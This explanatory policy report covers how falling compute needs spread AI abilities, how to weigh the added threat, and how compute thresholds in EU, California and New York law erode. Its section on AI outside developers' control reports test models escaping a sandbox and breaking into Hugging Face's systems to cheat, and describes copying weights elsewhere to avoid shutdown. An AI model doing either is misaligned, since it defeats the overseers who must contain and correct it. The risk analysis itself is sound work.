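Training data may become harder to get. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on material from human experts, according to the same essay, and most developers of small models cannot afford this. They can get part of the benefit by distilling a model someone else trained on such data, so their progress depends partly on other developers' decisions.

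A memory shortage that keeps a 32 GB card at $6,500 limits how many people own one, but it doesn't change whether a model fits. The shortage could also delay cards with more memory, but at the central rate, doubling the memory brings the forecast date forward by only seven or eight months.

### Errors to check for

The checklist below covers the mistakes most likely to change a forecast like this. The example about chips comes from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The "effective compute" figure comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which multiplies the growth in training runs by the gains from better training methods and post-training to get more than 30× a year.

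| Error | Sign that reveals it | Example of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chip gains twice | The rate comes from prices, and the forecast then adds a factor for better hardware | A new chip that supports lower precision cuts costs by 1.3×, and the forecaster counts it as both hardware and algorithmic progress |
| Using a training rate for memory | The source measures FLOP, but the forecast is in gigabytes | 10× instead of 3× a year moves the size method's date from December 2028 to July 2027 |
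| Mixing training rates with inference rates | The rate comes from the price of output, but the question is who can afford to train a model | A price cut for users becomes a fall in training cost that never happened |
| Treating "effective compute" as a rate of shrinking | The rate includes growth in spending on training | At 30× a year, the 20-fold reduction seems to take under 11 months |
| Extending a one-year slope for a decade | The end point is absurd | At 10× a year for ten years, a trillion-parameter model shrinks to 100 parameters |
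| Turning a one-off saving into a trend | The forecast passes a physical limit | Halving the bits every year takes a 4-bit model below 1 bit in the third year |
| Applying a speed-up to the wrong number | "Twice as fast" turns 3× a year into 6× | The correct rate is 9× a year |
| Counting only active parameters | The memory estimate is much smaller than the file people download | A trillion-parameter model seems to need 16 GB instead of 500 GB |
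| Crediting the compressed model with the original's score | The score and the file size belong to different versions | A model that fits only at 2 bits gets credit for its 16-bit results |
| Leaving the ability undefined | Two people could disagree about whether the event has happened | Osman's forecast came true in August 2026 by one standard and remains open by another |
| Leaving no room for failure | The probabilities reach 100% by the last date | The forecast ignores the chance that nobody publishes a suitable model |

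## Judging what cheaper AI adds to a threat

A forecast of when a model will run on a laptop is only one input to a threat assessment. People who gain access to the model may lack other things they need to do harm, or may already have another way to do the same harm. Defenders may also be better prepared by then.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, pictures a ladder in front of a gate. An actor who reaches the gate can carry out a particular harm. Money, skills, equipment and contacts are rungs that the actor already has. AI may add more, but any rungs still missing keep the gate out of reach. The same idea in numbers is:

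> Extra successes = actors who gain access × share who have everything else they need × (chance of success with the model − chance with their best alternative)

Both chances depend on the defences in place at the time. Here is an example with made-up figures:

| | Online fraud | A task that needs a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Actors who gain access | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who have everything else | 50% | 0.1% |
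| Chance with best alternative | 10% | 1% |
| Chance with the model | 14% | 3% |
| Extra successes | 20 | 0.02 |

The model triples the chance of success at the laboratory task but adds only a thousandth as many successes there as in fraud, because almost nobody has the necessary laboratory. The assessor must then multiply the added successes in each case by the harm one success does, which could be far more than a thousand times greater for the laboratory task.

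### Who gains access, and when

An actor with some money can rent a server instead of waiting until a model fits on a laptop. At 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.2 fits on a server with eight 80 GB chips. At $3 an hour for each chip, as in the earlier examples, the server costs $24 an hour, or about $4,000 a week. A criminal group could pay that from the day the weights are released. The date when a model fits on a laptop matters more for people who can't afford a server or don't want a hosting company to have records of what they do.

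Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how abilities spread among actors who train their own models. When training costs fall, more actors can reach a given ability (the access effect), and each actor can reach a higher ability with the same budget (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones.

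Suppose training costs fall tenfold a year. A leading developer has a fixed budget of $1 billion, a small company has $10 million and an individual has $100,000. Training a model with a dangerous ability, X, costs $1 billion in year 0.

| Year | Cost of a model with X | Who can afford it | What the leader's budget would have cost in year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | The leader | $1 billion |
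| 2 | $10 million | The leader and the small company | $100 billion |
| 4 | $100,000 | All three | $10 trillion |

The third column shows the access effect, and the last column shows the performance effect. By the time the small company has X, the leader may have found a more dangerous ability.

This model assumes that actors use only AI they train themselves, spend the same amount each year and benefit equally from better methods. The first assumption fails when developers release their models' weights. If the small company does so in year 2, the individual gets X two years earlier than in the table, provided they can run it. The other assumptions probably understate the leader's advantage, because leading developers have raised their spending faster than others and may keep better methods to themselves.

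However, more computing power does not always give a useful advantage. Pilz and colleagues note that programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program adds almost nothing. In automated trading, by contrast, being slightly faster than a rival can decide who makes the profit.

### When cheap models catch up with the frontier

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models with small training budgets, which they call "meek", will approach the performance of the best models. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Both benefit from chips that improve by 1.4× a year and algorithms that improve by 2.8×. The scaling law is

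> Loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

where C is training compute in FLOP, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. At the paper's starting point of 10²⁰ FLOP, the formula gives these gaps:

| Years | Bigger developer's spending | Gap in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times as much | 0.12 |
| 3 | 45 times | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 times | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 |
| 15 | 195 million times | 0.03 |

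The gap between the two developers peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, because neither can get below a loss of 1.7 and the bigger one has less and less room to improve. With an older scaling law, the gap peaks after about ten years.

A small gap in loss can still matter. Rounding the weights of Llama 2 7B to 3 bits each raised its loss by about as much as the gap after ten years (0.09 nats), and almost halved its score in school mathematics.

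Gundlach and colleagues expect people who only run models to catch up faster than those who train them, because the cost of running models has fallen quickly. In their data, the gap in MMLU-Pro scores between the best models and those costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had narrowed. They also compared models by number of parameters, as a rough substitute for training compute, but the results were inconclusive.

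*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a group that includes the same three researchers, shows that the conclusion depends on how one measures ability. If the measure has an upper limit, such as a test score of 100%, cheap models always catch up eventually because all models approach the limit. If it has no limit, and its growth is reasonably regular, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log(compute)), which itself grows extremely slowly. Otherwise a gap remains, and it may keep growing.

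The same ability can have measures of both kinds. The researchers illustrate this with METR's time horizon. They assume that the frontier's horizon doubles every seven months and that a developer with a fixed budget follows the same path at 55% of the speed, starting level with GPT-4 in March 2023. Their formulas give:

| Date | Frontier horizon | Cheap model's horizon | Frontier success on one-hour tasks | Cheap model's success |
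|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1.1 hours | 0.4 hours | 51% | 29% |
| March 2027 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| March 2029 | 120 hours | 5 hours | 98% | 80% |
| March 2031 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |
| March 2033 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | Almost 100% | 97% |

The gap in success rates shrinks from 33 points in March 2027 to 3 points in 2033, while the gap in time horizons keeps growing. If a threat consists of one-hour tasks, cheap models will eventually be almost as dangerous as frontier models. Frontier models will remain much more dangerous if the threat depends on completing longer projects than the defenders can.

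Fogelson and colleagues present these curves as illustrations rather than forecasts, and the frontier has already moved faster than they show. Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours in April 2026, while the formula gives less than four hours for that month.

Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so someone who only wants to beat humans gains nothing from a stronger program, though extra strength still matters against another program. Similarly, an attacker's cheap model may be good enough to deceive an unprepared person but fail against a network defended by a frontier model.

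Fogelson and colleagues suggest that some dangerous abilities do most of their harm once a model crosses a fixed threshold, such as being able to reliably guide a novice through key steps. Cheap models will probably cross such thresholds later. Other quantities, such as how many targets an attacker can reach or how well the attacker adapts to active defenders, may have no limit. An assessor should decide whether a threshold or an open-ended measure fits the threat before using any figure for the gap between cheap and frontier models.

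### How much computing power digital harm campaigns need

In *Small models, big threats*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Puri (2026) argues that rules aimed at large models miss a growing threat from small ones. The paper combines a study of model sizes with a simulation of harmful campaigns.

For the first part, Puri collected the average scores of more than 5,000 open-weight models on six benchmarks from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. For several scores between 30% and 50%, Puri tracked the size of the models that had exceeded it by each date. The size needed to score 35% fell about tenfold in a year, close to the densing law's factor of 11 to 12. Puri consulted many of the sources in May 2025, so this was probably the year up to then.

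For each score, Puri used the 25th percentile of size among the models above it (the size that a quarter of them do not exceed) rather than the smallest model. This makes the result less sensitive to a single unusual model. But if many people upload models of one small size, the 25th percentile can fall even though nobody has found a way to make a smaller model reach the score. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have tuned models to the benchmarks. The highest score on the leaderboard was only 52%, so the result provides little evidence about the most capable models.

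For the second part, Puri estimated the computing power needed for four campaigns based on real cases of disinformation, email fraud, voice-cloning fraud and fake sexual images. Each estimate started from the amount of text, images or audio involved. Puri measured how much computation such items took on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and varied the assumptions at random to get a range. Puri then multiplied the top of each range by ten and divided the bottom by ten to allow for missing steps and more efficient software.

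One V100, or one Apple desktop with an M2 Ultra chip, could handle a large part of every range. Ten V100s, which Puri says would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand, could handle even the top of each range. A rough calculation supports this for the disinformation campaign, which has at most 100,000 posts of 100 tokens, or 10 million tokens. Muse Glimmer would write them on one gaming card in 37 hours, and the simulated campaign lasts at least 15 days.

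Puri's simulation covers only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and Puri accepts that nobody has fully proved that such models are good enough. In one experiment Puri cites, language models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In others, people recognised fake faces or voices only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

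The simulation does not measure how much harm AI adds. The email fraud took place in 2015 and the disinformation campaign soon after, so neither needed today's language models. A language model also does not supply the access to a company's email accounts that the simulated fraudster starts with, or the 13,000 social media accounts that the real disinformation campaign used. Puri therefore gives good evidence that computing power is no longer an obstacle to these campaigns, but much weaker evidence that they will become more common or more effective.

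Puri also compares the campaigns with five ordinary uses of AI and concludes that all five need more computing power, but the paper's own figures don't support this. The disinformation posts take between 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Puri lists 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP for training a recommendation system, but only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ for a day of call-centre transcription. The overlap is still enough to support Puri's main point that no limit on computing power could stop these campaigns without also stopping a lot of ordinary business and research.

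### How far hardware limits each kind of threat

| Threat | Does hardware limit it? | What else the actor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and disinformation | Hardly at all | Accounts, an audience or victims, a way to collect money |
| Cyber operations | Somewhat, because the best open-weight models need a server | Targets with weaknesses, time before defenders respond |
| Biological misuse | Very little | Materials, a laboratory, hands-on skill |
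| AI outside its developer's control | A lot, while the most capable models are large | Machines to run on, a way to avoid shutdown |

**Fraud and disinformation.** Bengio and colleagues report that people already use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but that there is limited systematic data on how often this happens and how severe it is. In experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human writing. CSIS points out that propaganda also needs an audience and access to platforms. Since the content is already cheap to produce, lowering hardware requirements further would change little. Spam filters, checks on new accounts and delays on suspicious payments target what perpetrators still need, which is access to victims, accounts and money.

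**Cyber operations.** AI can do more of the work here because models can interact directly with code and networks. In AISI's July 2026 tests, open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones but cheaper to run. A 100-million-token attempt at AISI's 32-step simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' own prices. These prices are not for equal results, since the cheapest model did not get as far.

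GLM-5.3 is more capable than GLM-5.2. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software vulnerabilities, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on a harder test of exploiting vulnerabilities. Z.ai, the model's developer, reported these results.

GLM-5.3 doesn't fit on a gaming card. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) gives its base model 700 billion parameters, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion. The 700 billion figure is more plausible, because the version for Colibrì has the same layout as the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. Even 320 billion parameters would take 160 GB at 4 bits each, five times the card's memory. For now, people who have only a gaming computer can't run the model, but a group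 that can rent a server can.

AISI's simulated networks also lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms, so an AI's success in them is better evidence of a threat to poorly defended organisations than to well-defended ones.

**Biological misuse.** Materials and practical skill are much harder to obtain than computing hardware, which was never the main obstacle. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, was trained with about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3.

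CSIS summarises two trials of whether AI helps people plan and carry out laboratory work. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. (If 10% succeeded with the internet alone, that would mean about 34% succeeded with the model.) In the other, 153 people worked in a laboratory, and access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-stage task. A trial of that size could miss a moderate effect, and newer models may help more. But the results suggest that better protocols don't automatically lead to success in the laboratory.

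AI may help trained people more than novices. In research published in August 2026, scientists used specialised models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. CSIS says this took expert researchers, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. An assessor should therefore make separate estimates of the added risk from a well-equipped laboratory and from a novice with a laptop.

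The possible harm is large enough to justify preparation even if few people could cause it. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern.

**AI systems outside their developers' control.** In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to CSIS, they were looking for information to help them cheat on the test. The models did much of this without human direction, which shows that AI can already break into real systems. However, a model that breaks into another system is still running on its developer's computers, and the developer can switch it off.

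To keep running after that, a model would need a copy of its parameters on another machine with enough memory. A trillion-parameter model takes 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter, which limits it to servers whose owners would probably notice the load. A 15 GB model fits on one gaming card, and copying it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes 20 minutes. Falling memory requirements matter more for this threat than for the other three because they increase the number of machines that could run a copy.

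A small model would also need the skills to obtain machines and avoid detection, and by the time small models have those skills, defenders should have stronger models. Evaluators can look for early signs of them by testing small open-weight models as well as frontier ones. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven risks, including self-replication, and sets "yellow lines" as early warnings before the "red lines" that mark intolerable danger.

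### Should defenders assume that dangerous abilities will spread?

Some analysts consider the spread of dangerous abilities nearly certain and want defences in place before that happens. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable open-weight models, so it would make little difference if one company stopped publishing its own. In *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, a paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Lopez Conte (2026) writes that policy has not kept pace with the spread of such models to malicious groups.

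On this view, the most valuable time is after a frontier model first shows an ability and before many others have it. Heim and Pilz call this the "critical period" and want leading developers to use it to warn governments and supply defensive tools. AISI describes it as time for organisations with access to the best closed models to prepare.

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that selected defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable open-weight model arrived about five months later. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. It is less clear how much protection the head start gave, because a vulnerability remains dangerous until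 someone writes a fix and users install it. In a US government competition that CSIS describes, AI systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities but produced only 11 fixes.

Z.ai also gave defenders early access, but for much less time. It published GLM-5.3's weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks may be enough to find some vulnerabilities, but many organisations need longer to test and install fixes.

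There are also reasons to think that the frontier matters most and that cheap models mainly help defenders and ordinary users. The performance effect gives leading developers better models than attackers can run themselves, and their larger budgets let them run more copies. AISI notes that organisations can run open-weight models privately, adapt them to their tasks and use them for some kinds of safety research. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. If the most severe dangers appear first in the largest models, governments can address them, at least for a time, by overseeing a few companies.

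This argument works well for cybersecurity, where a defender can use the same skill to find a weakness and fix it. But it assumes that the defenders who need help will get it. Puri cites surveys in which organisations lacked the money, expertise or incentives to protect themselves against AI threats. A small hospital gains little from a better model if nobody there has time to use it.

The argument is weaker for biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Protecting the physical obstacles to making such an agent may work better. CSIS recommends stronger screening of orders for synthetic DNA, but says that an update to the American government's screening rules, due in August 2025, was still unfinished. Heim and Pilz also want governments to prepare ways, including tighter control of computing power,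 to delay the spread of abilities that are inherently hard to defend against.

For AI systems outside human control, how much cheaper AI adds to the threat depends on how many failures the world could survive. If one misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, every additional developer with a highly capable model adds to the danger. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that wide access might instead be protective if many well-behaved systems could together contain one that misbehaves. No evaluation has settled which of these possibilities is closer to the truth.

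A dated forecast helps defenders decide how fast to work. The forecast in the previous section gave a 20% chance that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would run on one gaming card by the end of June 2027, and a 40% chance by the end of that December. If a defence programme starts at the end of 2026, the chance that such a model arrives before the work is finished is 40% if the work takes a year and 20% if it takes six months.

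Defenders may already be late against attackers who can rent a server, since Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's long simulated cyberattacks. Organisations that such attackers might target should therefore fix known weaknesses now, regardless of when gaming cards are forecast to run such models.

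## What falling compute needs do to rules based on computing power

Several laws place duties on developers whose models took more than a fixed amount of computation to train. As the compute needed for an ability falls, newer models with that ability fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing, so more developers exceed it, and no fixed threshold can account for both changes.

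### Why laws use training compute

A rule that takes effect before a model's release needs a measure that is available by then. Nobody can test a model or count its users before it exists, but a developer has to reserve the chips for a large training run in advance. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the EU AI Act gives this as the reason developers should know before training ends that they will cross the threshold.

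*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that set compute apart from data, algorithms and finished models. Outsiders can detect it, because large training runs need a lot of equipment and power. Governments can deny it to people by restricting chip sales, and anyone with the records can count it.

Few organisations have enough computing power for the largest AI training runs. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in relatively few large data centres, according to *The Closing Window*, and a small number of factories make almost all the advanced chips. A government can therefore oversee these training runs by dealing with a handful of companies.

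Regulators still have to take the companies' figures on trust. Ansari found that no government had set up an independent technical way to check how much compute a developer used.

### The thresholds and who can change them

The official texts are the European Commission's *Article 51*, the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (SB 53) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act.

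| Law | Training compute above | Revenue test | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | The state legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | The state legislature |

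In the EU, a model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than the presumption implies. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. A much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, is a guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose, which brings lighter duties.

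The two American laws are very similar. Both count the computing power used in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Every developer above the threshold must publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Developers that also meet the revenue test must publish a safety framework and follow it.

The Commission can amend its threshold without a new law, and the Act requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after algorithmic improvements. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, once a year, starting by 1 January 2027. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers it covered, but amendments removed that power, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In New York, a new office can recommend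 changes through yearly reports from 2028. It can also make rules to implement the act, but the act does not explicitly let it change the threshold.

### How long an ability stays above a threshold

> Years = ln(compute first needed ÷ threshold) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

Suppose a developer first reaches a dangerous ability with 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2027. The table shows when the compute others need to reproduce it could fall below three levels: the EU threshold, what eight data-centre chips can do in a year, and what one gaming card can do in a year.

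| Compute needed falls by | Below 10²⁵ FLOP (EU threshold) | Below 10²³ FLOP (eight chips) | Below 3 × 10²¹ FLOP (one gaming card) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 2.1 years (early 2029) | 6.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 10× a year | 1 year (start of 2028) | 3 years | 4.5 years |
| 20× a year | 9 months (October 2027) | 2.3 years | 3.5 years |

(As in earlier examples, a data-centre chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and a gaming card 10¹⁴.)

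In this example, any improvement at all brings the compute needed below the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. An ability that first took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would stay above the threshold for about 18 months if compute needs fell 3× a year, 8 months at 10× and 6 months at 20×.

For developers who can learn from existing models, the best starting estimate is that compute needs fall 10× a year, though published estimates run from 3× to 60×. The last column is the least certain. At the 1.6× a year found in small training runs, it would take 22 years, rather than the 4.5 years at 10×, before one gaming card could do the job, and the card might still lack the memory.

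These dates show when someone could train such a model without crossing the threshold, though possibly nobody will. The threshold still works for the next dangerous ability if that ability also first appears in a very large training run. A fixed threshold can therefore alert a government to the first model with an ability but will miss many of the later ones.

### Whether to raise or lower the threshold

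Most of the pressure in Europe has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend 10²⁶ FLOP with regular reviews. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 tens of models were about to cross the existing threshold and the Commission had not committed to changing it. The official text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10²⁵ FLOP.

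Raising the threshold keeps the rule aimed at the most advanced models. Keeping it aimed at a particular ability requires the opposite. Suppose the threshold starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest training runs grow by 4.2× a year (their historical trend), and the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by 10× a year:

| Year | Threshold that follows the frontier | Threshold that follows the ability | Cost of a run at the lower threshold |
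|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | $200 million |
| 2 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | $2 million |
| 4 | 3.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | $20,000 |

(The costs scale up or down from the $200,000 training run in the first section, with chip prices held constant.)

By year 4, the two thresholds differ by a factor of about three million. The lower one would cover university groups and small companies, most of whose models would be unrelated to the dangerous ability. That is a strong reason not to lower a threshold that carries heavy duties. A legislature could instead set a high threshold for those duties and a lower one that triggers only a short test for the dangerous ability.

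California's lawmakers chose a definition that follows the frontier, and the department's recommendations must keep it on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) also includes a finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

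Yearly reviews may also be too slow. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, it will fall that much between one set of recommendations and the next, and further before the legislature votes on them.

### Why reasoning and distillation escape a training threshold

A training threshold counts the computation used to produce a model's parameters. This includes reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason, since it changes the parameters. The threshold doesn't count computation used to run the finished model, even when the model reasons for longer or tries a problem many times.

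*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an example in which a model that answers directly would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training to gain an ability, while one that reasons at length or makes many attempts would need only 10²⁴. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has about 91 billion parameters. Generating a million tokens of reasoning with it takes 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about seven and a half minutes of arithmetic on one data-centre chip. A regulator who looks only for large training runs would miss this model.

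Distillation escapes compute thresholds because most of the computation went into training the teacher. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that EU developers must count the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but this makes little difference. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, so writing the 4 billion tokens assumed in the earlier example would take about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training the student on those tokens brings the total to roughly 10²¹ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold. The student's original pre-training adds far more, but it can also stay below 10²⁵ FLOP.

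In the EU, someone who modifies an existing model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold is about 3,000 times the compute this distillation used. Smaller versions of a general-purpose model still count as general-purpose, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). But that classification brings only the lighter duties, not those for systemic risk.

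The original version of New York's act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. That version would not have covered training as cheap as the $1,600 run in the R1 example, and the amended text has no distillation clause.

One response is to test models regardless of their training compute. The EU's power to designate models below the threshold allows for this, but somebody first has to notice that such a model is dangerous. Regular tests of the best small open-weight models would help.

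Another response is to oversee how models are used. Ansari reviews 20 ways to do this, including identity checks on cloud customers like those banks perform. Fifteen of the 20 already have some technical basis in commercial products. But none would be adequate against a state that runs its own models, and fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs does. Most of these methods depend on a company that serves the model, so they fail when people run it on their own machines.

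### A prohibition on large training runs

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI argues that governments should prepare much stricter rules because compute thresholds are becoming less effective. Barnett describes an international agreement that would ban training runs above a set amount of compute. Governments would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that undermines the threshold, such as work on more efficient general-purpose training or on spreading one training run across many small sites. People could keep using existing models. Barnett wants governments to prepare now so they could impose these limits later, and does not recommend an immediate halt.

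The plan focuses on training because restricting use is much harder. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest open-weight models take up about 1 TB, so anyone can copy them onto an ordinary disk. Training also leaves copies on many chips, and nobody has found a way to prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch even small clusters.

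Barnett rates algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse and the spread of untracked chips as "difficult" to reverse. This seems right, because inspectors can find and remove chips but cannot make researchers forget a method. Each algorithmic advance would force governments to lower the threshold and monitor smaller clusters. Barnett expects the approach to fail by the time one consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model. If the first such model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the table above puts that point 3.5 to 9.4 years after it.

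Checking compliance would also take time. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately if governments let them in, but most technical methods still need years of development. One promising idea is to give a group of chips, such as 128, fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to the outside. The group could then send out text but not the much larger updates that a shared training run requires.

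Meters built into the chips would give stronger assurance, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. In the shortest case, 5.5 years, the compute needed for a fixed ability would fall by a factor of about 420, even at a rate of 3× a year. The meters would therefore have to enforce a much lower threshold than the one that applied when their design began.

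### Would limits on compute slow the research itself?

Researchers need computing power to discover better methods, so a limit on compute might also slow the erosion of compute-based rules. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea on 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or earlier models in the same families. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware.

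Many of the innovations needed very little computation. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one modern data-centre chip could do in about 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible computation because they only rearrange a calculation without changing its result. Some of these still needed many chips at once for a short test.

Barnett also found that limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very tight.

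The count gives every innovation equal weight, although some matter far more than others. Most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule. Either cap would have allowed the transformer. But Chinchilla, the model that confirmed the rule at scale, took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, far more than GPT-2, so a cap might have delayed one of the two most valuable discoveries.

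The estimates also leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the research used more compute than they suggest. But researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully, and might look for methods that work well in small models. Such methods would help someone train a capable model on modest hardware.

Caps on computing power may have more effect in future. Among innovations that used a significant amount of computation, the amount required grew by about 2.5× a year. If this continues, the median requirement will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s.

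These results help explain why MIRI's plan restricts research as well as training. But a university department can own eight data-centre chips, so rules strict enough to stop small experiments would also restrict ordinary academic work. They would affect businesses too, since many ordinary workloads need as much computation as harmful ones, as Puri's study of small models suggests. If rival governments did not trust the monitoring, they might insist on disconnecting the chips altogether, and people could no longer use existing models. Barnett accepts that restrictions would delay benefits as well as risks and considers the trade worthwhile.

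Restrictions on research would also be hard to enforce, because a government could run a secret research programme. Restrictions on human researchers would achieve little once AI systems could do the research. Restricting research may also be less necessary if, as Forethought argues, a cap on large training runs would by itself hold back many efficiency gains.

### Thresholds as a first filter, and the alternatives to them

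Heim and Koessler defended a more modest role for thresholds in their 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds*. They consider training compute the best available way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They argue that regulators should then test those models, base any safety requirements on the results, and update the threshold as the technology changes. The EU's system comes close to this, because developers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate other models.

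A compute threshold misses dangerous models trained with less compute than the threshold. It works best for new abilities, which tend to appear first in the largest training runs. For abilities that several models already have, regulators need tests that don't depend on training compute.

The American policy analyst Dean Ball considers compute thresholds ineffective. According to Ansari's summary, the researcher Sara Hooker similarly argues that the link between training compute and risk is unstable, and that much depends on how people use a model. The link does change over time, since newer models can outscore older ones trained with ten times as much compute. But among models trained with the same methods, those trained with more compute still tend to be more capable. No other measure is available so early, which is a good reason to keep the threshold for modest duties such as notification.

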